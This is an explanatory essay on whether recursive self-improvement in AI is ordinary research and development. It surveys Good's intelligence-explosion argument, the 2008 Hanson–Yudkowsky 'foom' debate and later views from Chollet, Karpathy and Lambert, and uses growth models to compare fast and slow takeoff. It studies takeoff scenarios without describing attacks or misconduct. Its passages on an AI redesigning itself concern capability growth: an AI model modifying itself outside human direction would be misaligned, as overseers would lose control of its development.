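# The argument that recursive self-improvement is ordinary research and development

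## The loop in question and the debate about it

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems. It includes a language model writing some of the code for training its successor, and it would also include a laboratory that ran without human staff. The process is a feedback loop, meaning that its output later becomes an input. Many people expect this loop to accelerate, because better AI does better research, which produces still better AI in less time. Others see nothing new in it, since toolmakers have always used tools to make better tools, firms use their own products, and a growing economy reinvests what it makes. If AI that improves AI is another loop of this kind, it is ordinary research and development, and AI progress should resemble earlier technical progress, with many firms adding many small innovations over years. People who expect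 this are gradualists about AI, though they need not expect its effects to be small.

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known version of the argument in 2008, in a long online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The idea they debated was already more than forty years old.

### Good's argument and the step it takes for granted

The idea of the loop came from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion"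 would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated this as a chain. It starts with a machine that is more intelligent than its makers by some margin. Its greater intelligence lets it design a better machine than they could, so it can produce a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same margin. The successor can do the same. After enough steps, the latest machine is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

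The step from each machine to the next relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to attack it. He gives the example of a series in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If every generation instead gained 10 per cent, the tenth machine would be about 2.6 times as intelligent as the starting point, and intelligence would keep growing without limit. When the gains halve each time, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, so there is no intelligence explosion.

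The size of the steps also doesn't determine how long they take. If each machine were 10 per cent better than its maker but took twice as long to build as the one before, and the first took a year, the tenth would take 512 years. To address this, Chalmers adds the premise that the machine researchers will run on hardware much faster than brains. Good's short argument has no such premise. He assumes that each improvement makes the next one come at least as fast, and that the next one will be at least as big.

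Whether Good's conclusion holds is an empirical question that economists have recently taken up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote the conclusion and point out that it may fail if ideas become harder to find as research goes on, or if some input that AI cannot supply becomes a bottleneck for the whole loop.

### The exchange of 2008

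Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had done more than anyone to popularise the term "recursive self-improvement". Starting in November 2008, they argued in alternating posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

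"Foom", in the title, is slang for the disputed event in which a generally intelligent AI improves its own capabilities very quickly. "Takeoff" is the more sober word for the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, and writers divide takeoffs by speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasts months or years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines speed by economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first completes one in a single year, and fast otherwise.

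Hanson doubted the story in which a small team of AIs, or even one AI, improves itself in private and then overtakes everybody else. He opened with an imaginary company that plans to do the same with ordinary tools, asked what would persuade an investor that the plan could work, and then asked why the AI version deserved more belief. He thought growth might become much faster, but doubted that one project would achieve this alone. In an essay of the same year, quoted in Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Hanson suggested that the world economy, then doubling about every 15 years, might come to double in somewhere between a week and a month.

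Yudkowsky wanted to show that one project could pull far ahead of the rest. A few days into the debate, Hanson wrote a post listing conditions that let the best competitor in a field do this, such as unequal resources or designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky commented that the post should have been called "Local vs. Global Takeoff", and he proposed another condition, "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He focused mostly on this and on how early wins make later ones easier. He also used recursivity to explain why human brains had taken over the world while Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who wanted to use computers to build better computer tools, had not. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood "recursivity" and did not see why AIs should build up an advantage any faster than human teams with tools. The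 two men kept returning to this disagreement for the rest of the debate.

### Slowing, exponential and faster than exponential

Economists measure "any faster" with an elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. If 1 per cent more fertiliser gives 0.5 per cent more wheat, the elasticity of wheat with respect to fertiliser is 0.5.

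For self-improvement, the output is the rate of progress and the input is the level already reached. If an AI's capability doubles while its developer's staff and computing power stay constant, and it then adds twice as much capability per year as before, its percentage growth has not changed and the elasticity is 1. If it adds more than before but less than twice as much, percentage growth has fallen and the elasticity is below 1. If the elasticity is above 1, percentage growth rises with every doubling. The table shows how many years an AI would need to reach various multiples of its starting capability if the first doubling took two years in each case.

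| Elasticity of progress to capability | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 14.5 | slower than exponential |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | exponential |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | faster than exponential |

All three rows involve feedback. In the top row, each doubling of capability takes longer than the last, so Cunningham and colleagues describe this kind of growth as "fizzling out", even though the AI adds more capability each year than the year before. Someone who looked only at those yearly amounts would report acceleration. They call the bottom row self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without added staff or computing power. Exponential growth is the exact boundary between the two. A real AI company has several loops running at once, and their strengths add up, so the total can pass 1 even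 if no single loop does.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty. Even the faster rate is too slow for what most believers in an intelligence explosion have in mind. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 18 months, and goes to infinity at month 18.

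The bottom row of the table behaves in the same way. Its doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and the sum never exceeds four years, so the curve turns vertical at year four. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expresses doubt that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. When a model predicts infinite growth, some factor it leaves out must begin to limit growth before that point. One candidate is the time each round of the loop takes. Designing and training a new model takes weeks or months, and if that time has a minimum, however short, then only finitely many rounds fit into any period and the curve never turns vertical. Growth can still be faster than exponential, so proving that it cannot become infinite adds very little to the gradualist case.

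Past acceleration is also weak evidence that acceleration will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known 1960 model it reaches infinity in 2026. As Thorstad points out, demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic, so a program that gains 400 points a year improves linearly by rating, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold each year. Researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence in general, so a claim that AI capability grows exponentially or faster means little without a specified measure.

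### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The term "recursive self-improvement" came into wide use in June 2026, after the AI company Anthropic published a report on how much its own models contribute to its engineering. People soon used it to mean different things. In a note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, sorted the definitions by what each requires of the feedback loop. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback in which a model's capabilities help improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's report, require full autonomy, meaning an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people.

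Older usage also required that the AI work on itself, not on some other, newer AI. Yudkowsky's "seed AI" in 2007, for example, was one designed to understand and modify itself. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* makes a similar distinction. It calls replacing human AI researchers with artificial ones "easy" and an AI rewriting itself, with memories and goals intact, "hard". The difference matters for what the successor will be like, but much less for how fast progress goes.

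Most of the apparent disagreement about recursive self-improvement is over what the term means. If any feedback counts, the gradualist is right, but only trivially. Cunningham and colleagues remark that a definition of this sort "could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity". AI met it years ago, when researchers used AI to find better methods for training neural networks (2016) and for multiplying matrices (2022). Under the same definition, the opposite camp can announce that recursive self-improvement has begun. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article of June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems. Favaro and Clark wrote of their own company's position, "We are not there yet". Yet both companies had reported that their models wrote or co-wrote roughly the same large share of their code.

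On the stricter definitions, the gradualist has to defend an empirical claim that could turn out false. Ordinary research and development does not usually sustain its own acceleration, so if AI research is ordinary, its elasticity should also be below 1. In a very rough calculation from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was below this threshold but getting stronger.

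Full autonomy raises a different problem for the comparison, because no earlier industry has taken people out of its own research. Precedents therefore cannot settle whether removing them would change how the loop behaves or be one more step in a long history of automation. Autonomy would not guarantee acceleration, however. New ideas could still get harder to find in a laboratory without people, while a laboratory full of people with very good tools might pass the threshold. For this reason, the two METR researchers and their co-authors decided against using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and instead asked how strong the feedback is.

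### Existence, strength and location

It is easy to establish that a loop exists, because AI systems do work that goes into later AI systems. Its strength has to be measured by finding out how much faster research goes with more capable AI, how quickly ideas run out, and how much limits on computing power or human judgement slow progress. Neither the loop's existence nor its strength depends on what people call the process.

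Where the acceleration happens is a separate question from how fast it is, but people debating takeoff tend to tie the two together unintentionally. As Christiano first describes them, a fast takeoff is a breakthrough inside a small group, and a slow one spreads over the wider economy or a large firm. But fast growth can also be widespread, as in Hanson's economy that doubles every month, which is as explosive as anything in Yudkowsky and doesn't have to belong to a single firm. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case at the other extreme, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy lag behind. The loop would then be strong inside the laboratory, but economic growth outside might hardly change.

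## Later versions of the argument, from chip design to language models

Since 2008 other writers have made the argument using the examples of chips, companies, science and, most recently, language models. All of them point to a feedback loop that already exists, but they draw different conclusions from it. Some deny that AI research adds a new loop, while others accept that it does but deny that the loop will be strong or that it will run inside a single project. An objection to one version may therefore not apply to another.

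### Chips and the companies that make them

By 2010, a version of the argument based on measured trends was circulating online. Engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of computers, so chip design is already a case of recursive self-improvement. Suppose each generation of chips has twice the computing power of the last, but designing the next one takes twice as much computing. The two doublings cancel out, so each generation takes as long as the one before, and computing power grows exponentially at a steady rate. On this view, forecasters should not adjust the historical trend to account for self-improvement, because the trend already includes its effect. The claim that this loop produces exponential growth at best is at least testable, since a process that fed its output back into itself and sustained faster-than-exponential improvement would refute it.

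A trend reflects a feedback loop only at the strength the loop had at the time. Computers did part of the design work on each chip and engineers did the rest, and faster chips did not make the engineers think faster. If machines take over more of the work, the same loop can have a much larger effect. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a forum post from the early days of AI coding tools, gives a rough calculation. When AI can do half the tasks in AI research, the staff can concentrate on the other half, which is loosely like doubling their number. At 90 per cent, it is like having ten times as many staff. By the same arithmetic, 99 per cent would be like having a hundred times as many, so going from 90 to 99 per cent would multiply the effective staff by ten, as going from zero to 90 did. A trend measured early in this process would therefore give little indication of the later increases.

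The calculation assumes that staff are the only limit and that research gets no harder, and the post gives reasons to doubt both. Chipmakers, for example, had to increase their research spending drastically to keep up the historical pace. This suggests that the loop in chip design was too weak to sustain the pace alone, which supports the gradualist's view. But the curve also reflects decades of growing budgets, so nobody can read the loop's strength directly from it.

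In about 2014 the novelist Ramez Naam applied the argument to chipmakers rather than chips. A large chip company combines thousands of engineers with many computers to design things that no individual could, so in that sense it is already superintelligent. It also uses its own products to design better ones, yet it has not far outpaced the rest of the world. Naam was disputing the strength of the feedback loop, but his example is also a problem for Good's argument, which requires only a designer of machines that is better than any person.

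The forum post makes a similar point with a parable about a manufacturer that puts all its profits into research. Better methods bring in more profit, which pays for more research, until the company makes everything on Earth and starts on other planets. No real company has managed this, and the post explains why with an example. If a firm spends $10 million a year on production and pays $5 million for a process that is 3 per cent more efficient, it saves $300,000 a year. The research does save money, but the firm needs more than 16 years to recover what it spent, so the savings are too small to fund a larger round of research.

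A company is a doubtful stand-in for a superintelligent machine, however. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. He takes this as a sign that human brains combine badly, since they can cooperate only through slow speech and writing. One chess game is weak evidence, and engineers can divide up the design of a chip in a way that players can't divide up the choice of a move. Still, if a company of 10,000 people is much less capable than a mind 10,000 times the size would be, the absence of runaway self-improvement in companies is little evidence about what such a mind would do.

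### Science as the precedent

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), François Chollet, an AI researcher who later created the neural-network library Keras, looked for recursive self-improvement in science. He noted that each discovery gives scientists better tools and theories for making the next. By his estimate, the number of scientists also grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he judged that physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years. He argued that this was because the first people in a field make the easy, important discoveries and leave harder, less important ones for everyone else.

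He illustrated this with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, all with the same capacity for effort, and each makes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries within that capacity. Over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed an average of 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246.

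Chollet then imagined an AI that studies AI and builds every finding into itself. Each finding speeds up its work but is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. The total value of the findings therefore approaches a ceiling, and so does the AI's speed. Near that ceiling, it makes discoveries at a nearly constant rate, but its progress falls toward zero because the discoveries keep losing value. With exponentially growing computing power, it could make linear progress.

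The result depends on the factor being constant, which the simulation supports poorly. The second researcher achieved 61 per cent less than the first, but the third achieved only 21 per cent less than the second. With a constant factor, the third would have scored about 120. Chollet also acknowledged that he had no data on real discoveries. He allowed that an AI with plenty of big discoveries ahead of it could improve exponentially for a while, and the case for an intelligence explosion doesn't require that improvement to continue forever.

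Chollet returned to the subject in November 2017 with *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in tools, books and institutions. In his view, civilisation as a whole builds AI, and a better brain would be one more component of that civilisation. Civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for a very long time, and he thinks progress has stayed roughly linear because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In an interview clip from AI Podcast, *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and gives the same reason for expecting no explosion. He therefore accepts that the loop exists but denies that it is strong or local, the latter because he thinks no single AI could do the work of the civilisation around it.

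Chollet's other examples of self-improving systems included robots that build better robots, empires that conquer the means for further conquest, and invested money. Yudkowsky answered that a nuclear chain reaction is also a positive feedback loop, and that putting fast and slow loops in one category doesn't make the fast ones behave like the slow ones. He called the mistake of thinking it does "precedented, therefore harmless". He also argued that people often find ways around bottlenecks, since otherwise the world economy could not have kept growing exponentially. He guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but used ordinary computers might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would have to wait for experiments.

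The figure of 50 is only a guess, but it shows that Chollet left open how much progress could speed up before a bottleneck held it back. A bottleneck that limits progress to 50 times its present speed is very different from one that limits it to twice. The two men disagreed less about the historical record than it seems. Yudkowsky cited world output against the claim of linear progress, but Chollet was talking about scientific understanding, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed with him about that in recent decades. He attributed the linear progress to the way human institutions organise research, and did not expect a single unified AI to have the same problem.

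The computer scientist Ed Felten gave the case for diminishing returns a mathematical form in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. Chess programs had gained rating points at a nearly constant rate for more than 30 years, although their computing power grew exponentially and their algorithms improved at a similar pace. Felten supposed that machine design works the same way, so that each doubling of a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to the speed at which it improves itself. If I is intelligence and T is time, the rate of improvement dI/dt is then proportional to log I. Intelligence grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth, and the elasticity of progress to capability falls towards zero as capability rises. Felten couldn't prove that machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible.

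Chess is a doubtful guide because a steady gain in rating is also an exponential gain in the odds of winning, and the chess record doesn't show which of the two corresponds to research speed. Felten also argued that growth could not become infinite and then treated exponential growth as the fastest remaining case, but growth can be faster than exponential and still be finite.

### From one machine to a research system

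Good's argument is about a machine that designs its successor, and much of the later debate was about one AI rewriting its own code. The engineer Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* instead describes recursive improvement as the automation of research and development that is already distributed over many people and programs. Each tool takes over part of the work, and better tools help build the next ones.

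Drexler concedes more than Naam or Chollet. He accepts that the loop may become strong, since people could keep automating research until humans do little of it. He denies only that the loop must sit inside a single self-modifying agent. One company could still own most of the tools, which would make the loop local in the sense that matters for competition between companies.

Language-model development already works much like this. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of Meta, which has used existing models to filter out poor training data and write better data for later models. No model rewrites itself in this process, and the newsletter's author expects companies to keep employing people to oversee it for many years.

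### "Business as usual"

In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early days, whether a million copies of an AI that could do Karpathy's job, working in parallel, would set off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said he expected one but called it "business as usual", because it had been under way for decades. Language models help engineers build the next language models, just as compilers, search engines and code editors helped them before. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the figures for economic output and could not find it. Each had spread so slowly that growth stayed on the same curve, and he expected it to stay at about 2 per cent a year with AI.

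Karpathy denies that the loop is new and doubts that it will get much stronger. The word "explosion" makes his modest forecast sound dramatic, since an economy growing at 2 per cent a year doubles only every 35 years. Economic output is also weaker evidence than it looks, because growth might have slowed without computers. In that case, computers contributed a lot even though the growth curve stayed the same. Growth across the whole economy also doesn't measure how fast AI is improving inside a laboratory.

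Patel objected that AI able to replace a person entirely would differ from earlier tools because it would be labour itself, as if billions of extra people had joined the economy. He said that growth had risen about tenfold with the Industrial Revolution without any single magical invention. Karpathy replied that computers had also taken over work people used to do. He added that AI would manage some tasks and fail at others, and that a flexible, fully general worker would not arrive all at once.

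That last point changed the argument. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Karpathy was partly denying the premise of human-level AI, and the complaint has some merit. Patel had asked what follows if AI can do everything a researcher does, and Karpathy defended his forecast by predicting that AI would fall short of this for a long time. He may be right, but the long history of compilers and search engines can't establish a prediction about what AI will be able to do.

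In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case that AI will spread slowly through the economy. They argue that it will take decades to transform the economy because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from it. Felten had made a related point about computing power. By his estimate, it had improved about ten-billion-fold without changing human life on anything like that scale, because people first had to find ways to turn it into things they value. These arguments are evidence against the economy changing suddenly, but not against a strong self-improvement loop inside the laboratory.

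### Self-improvement with losses

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, grants in his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* that AI models are becoming central to the development of their successors. He also grants that they may soon be able to replace most remote workers, which Karpathy's forecast rules out for the near future. Lambert still expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. A takeoff would require AI to keep improving itself, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the process to run without losing efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions.

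Part of the friction comes from the kind of research AI can do. An AI agent can run experiments to lower a model's error on a test set, because the test returns a clear score. But a lower error doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. The best researchers also have to make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He recalls that during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, many people had high hopes for software that automatically searched for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

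Each additional agent also helps less than the one before. A researcher with three or four agents gains a great deal, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much faster a job gets when only part of it can be split up. If 90 per cent of a project can be split among agents, ten agents make it about 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast. No number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before.

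The ceiling holds only while a tenth of the project cannot be shared out. If AI learned to share out 99 per cent of it, the limit would rise to a hundredfold. Lambert answers that AI models will run short of good ideas for directing other agents, just as people do, and that the models are too alike to add much variety. This is his judgement from experience, and he does not measure how quickly the returns fall. He also expects competition for money and computing power inside companies, where people will still decide which projects get resources, to slow progress, but only slightly.

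Lambert's version depends the least on historical analogy. He accepts that there is a new loop but argues that it will be too weak for a fast takeoff. He bases this on research that laboratories are doing now. He reports that by 2026 models were moving from low-level code towards decisions about the design of new models. The earlier forum post had called this kind of change a necessary but not sufficient sign of a coming takeoff. Lambert sees it as real progress within existing methods, but doubts that it will lead to discoveries as large as the ones that made reasoning models possible.

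## Yudkowsky's reply: in past progress the researcher stayed the same

All these versions compare AI research with an earlier process that used its own products to improve. Yudkowsky replies that the human brain did the improving in nearly every case and never itself improved. His reply is older than most of these versions. He set it out in June 2008, five months before the main debate, in a post that he and Hanson include in their book.

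### The protected level

Yudkowsky treats evolution and human intelligence as examples of optimisation processes, which find rare good designs among a huge number of possible ones. Car parts shuffled at random would almost never form a car that drives, so a working car is a sign that such a process produced it. He then separates the designs from the process that finds them. In biology, the designs include cats and butterflies, and the process is natural selection.

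One adaptation can make others possible, so the designs of organisms may improve at an accelerating rate. But a better cat doesn't change how natural selection works. Yudkowsky calls natural selection a protected level because the organisms it produces barely change it. There were a few exceptions, such as sex, which let selection combine genes from two parents. He thinks these rare changes separate the main epochs in the history of life.

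Throughout human history, each discovery has helped scientists make the next, but discoveries haven't changed the brain, and scientists still work with the same kind the first farmers had. Writing and the scientific method do change how people think, but Yudkowsky considers these changes shallow compared with what the brain contributes. Telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment doesn't make it a scientist, and no known training can turn an arbitrary person into Einstein.

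Yudkowsky argued that an AI doing research could also change the researcher, by redesigning itself. Suppose programmers give an AI the ordinary task of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one and start its next task with a better memory. The processor's instructions and the laws of physics stay fixed, but the part of the AI that chooses designs can change. Yudkowsky expected this to produce a rapid increase in capability at some point, over weeks or hours. He admitted that he was reasoning only by analogy when he compared AI with the history of life. He also said that a weak AI would gain nothing from access to its own code, because it would not know how to improve it.

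Yudkowsky thought that small improvements to human intelligence could speed up growth without causing anything like an explosion. If people began taking a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could well believe that the world economy would come to double about every seven years, roughly twice as fast as in 2008.

### Weak, strong and sustained recursion

Whether an AI can change itself is a different question from how much it gains by doing so. To explain the second, Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) describes a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. He buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the interest, and believes he is now benefiting from compound interest. Yudkowsky's test is to ask how an extra $10,000 would change the man's later income. The table shows the results for four habits, with bonds that pay 5 per cent.

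| Habit | Immediate rise in yearly income from the extra $10,000 | Type of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Buys one bond and spends the interest | none | one-off |
| Buys a $100 bond every year | none | repeated, but unaffected by what he earns |
| Invests 0.1 per cent of everything he receives | $0.50 | sustained but weak |
| Invests half of everything he receives | $250 | sustained and strong |

Recursion is sustained if extra output keeps raising later output, round after round. It is strong if the rise is large.

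A compiler that compiles itself is like the single bond. Compilers translate programs into machine code, and an optimising compiler also makes them faster. Run on its own code, it produces a faster copy of itself, but the copy makes the same improvements as the original, so a second pass gains nothing. Yudkowsky considers one exception, a compiler that stops looking for improvements after a set time, because a faster copy would get further before stopping. If the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster and later gains stay in proportion, the total gain rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8 per cent, and never passes 25. Each gain is a fifth of the last, which Yudkowsky would write as k = 0.2. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the number of further neutrons that each neutron releases. A chain reaction dies out if k is 0.9994 but grows if k is 1.0006.

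EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, had much more freedom to change itself. It worked with rules of thumb, some of which could improve other rules and themselves. For example, it began with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It designed fleets for the war game *Traveller* and became champion without ever having played a human before. Yudkowsky judged it more recursive than either evolution or humanity. Yet it ran out of improvements, even though Lenat helped it discard rules. Yudkowsky's explanation was that it searched too slowly, because its changes were either blind or came from simple procedures. Hanson complained that this ignored Lenat's own explanation, which had led Lenat to start Cyc, a huge hand-built store of everyday knowledge.

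Whichever explanation is right, EURISKO is an awkward case for Yudkowsky. It had less of a protected level than any earlier system and still stalled, so removing the protection is not enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky's example of weak recursion is Engelbart's tools. In 1962 Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computer tools. His team developed many features of modern computing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

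Yudkowsky gave two main reasons why Engelbart's loop was weak. The first was that the tools helped only with the visible part of thinking. A word processor makes it easier to move sentences around, but the brain still has to think of them. If Engelbart overestimated the effort lost to typewriters by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent. The second was that Engelbart's team depended on progress made elsewhere. If a group produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up its total progress by only 0.5 per cent.

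These percentages are illustrations, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had measured the real effect. The second reason does not depend on brains, so it would also apply to an AI project that bought its chips and electricity from other companies, until its AI could do their work too. This supports Hanson's doubt that an acceleration would stay inside one project.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson pointed out that growth economists already study which innovations raise growth rates and which do not. He asked how Yudkowsky's distinction between improving a product and improving the process compared with theirs. He called Yudkowsky's distinction a new and untested theory, and said his own forecasts relied on ideas that social scientists had examined for decades. He added that many important innovations let people change things they previously had to take as given, yet growth rates have very rarely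 changed. He saw no reason to call an innovation recursive only if it altered the mind.

Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's claim that everything proceeds faster after one of the rare changes to an optimisation process. He took this to predict that growth sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. He found little support for it. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two were on the list, both in the second group. The arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates by similar amounts. Writing could hardly have caused farming, he argued, because few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, which he attributed instead to networks of specialists. He concluded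 that an AI might be able to change every part of itself and still lack the wisdom to make useful changes.

Yudkowsky replied that population and output are poor measures of how well a process designs things. For example, wolves that hunt better but need more food may replace the old kind and end up fewer in number. He would look instead at how quickly new adaptations replace old ones. He conceded that his theory had many adjustable parameters and said he used it to make predictions about AI only when the question looked easy. Hanson answered that if the theory couldn't be connected to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to support it.

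Hanson was right to check Yudkowsky's claim about when history sped up against history itself. Yudkowsky replied that the connection was too complicated to test that way. He may be right, but a theory that hard to check gives little support to a forecast of weeks or hours.

However, farming and industry both arose without any redesign of the brain, so neither example in Hanson's record shows what happens when the brain changes. The arrival of humans is closer to such a case, and by Hanson's figures that jump was no larger than the other two, but he said he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment.

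Yudkowsky also weakened his own premise when he explained that farming mattered because it supported a hundred times as many people, and therefore a hundred times as many brains. Even if each researcher stayed the same, past progress already had one feedback loop, in which progress increased the number of researchers and so the amount of research.

In December, in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about what "recursive" meant. Hanson said that if it meant accelerating growth, nobody yet knew whether AI research was recursive, and if it meant a loop of factors that reinforce each other, nobody knew whether the loop would accelerate. Yudkowsky accepted neither definition. He said that adding a recursion means replacing y = F(t), where progress y depends on time t, with dy/dt = F(y), where the rate of progress depends on the progress already made.

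Steady progress, with y proportional to t, then becomes exponential. Logarithmic progress becomes dy/dt = log y, which is Felten's model of machine design and grows barely faster than a straight line. If F levels off, progress ends up linear. So recursion in this sense doesn't guarantee an explosion, as Yudkowsky himself said. Hanson then asked how Engelbart could be "not recursive enough" under a definition that a process either meets or doesn't. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's improvements had not sped up his engineering enough to produce further improvements. After that answer, the two were disagreeing about how strong the recursion was.

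### A chipmaker, a university and a hiring department

Yudkowsky applied his test to a chipmaker by imagining that Intel's engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998, or received sealed ones from 2018. He guessed that chips, which doubled in power every 18 months, would take perhaps 19 months with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones. He thought computers were a small part of Intel's costs compared with salaries and factories. One reader replied that engineers could not simulate the latest chips on 1998 hardware. Another, who had worked at Intel, thought progress there rose almost in proportion to computing power, and guessed that computers from ten years ahead would let engineers finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster, although shrinking transistors might not speed up at all.

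Nobody tested either guess, but the disagreement shows a limit of Yudkowsky's distinction. The engineers' brains are the same in both guesses, so we can't work out how strong the loop is just from knowing that the brain is protected. Better tools alone might produce a strong loop, although it would be stronger still if the engineers ran as software on the chips they designed.

Some of a university's students become its researchers and teach the next students. This loop continues, but each round takes many years, most graduates leave, and other universities can read the research. Yudkowsky would classify teaching as a change in knowledge that leaves the brain as it was. How much this matters depends on how much of a scientist's ability comes from the brain. His chimpanzee example shows that science requires something like a human brain, but a human with no education would not do physics either.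 If Chollet is right that most human intelligence lies in tools, books and institutions, universities have been improving the researcher for centuries.

A firm that improves its hiring also changes who does the work. Good recruiters can hire better recruiters, who hire better engineers. But the firm can hire only people who exist. Once it employs the best people available, better recruiting gains it almost nothing, so the improvements shrink much as the compiler's do. An AI developer can go further because it can build new kinds of researchers as well as hire existing people.

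### An AI laboratory in 2026

At AI laboratories in 2026, models write training code and run experiments, while people choose the projects and decide which results to keep. No model rewrites itself, but each can be better than the last at helping to build its successor. Part of the process that designs AI now improves with each generation, while the people who direct it still have the same brains. Yudkowsky's example of the IQ drugs fits this situation better than his example of an AI that redesigns its own memory, because the drugs also changed only part of what had been protected. He expected the drugs to bring faster growth without an explosion.

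Recursive self-improvement therefore differs in kind from earlier research in one respect, because a better AI model can be a better researcher. Better microscopes and compilers never raised the limit that the human brain sets on how well a person can think. This difference removes one reason to expect the feedback loop to stay as weak as earlier ones, but it doesn't show how strong the loop will become.

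In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Sunehag of Google DeepMind proposes a way to define the degree by comparing each system with the successor it helps to make. If the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, he calls this positive recursive gain. He counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a sequence of systems. He measures each improvement from the system that makes it, because a better AI might reach an old target more easily without finding its own next step any easier.

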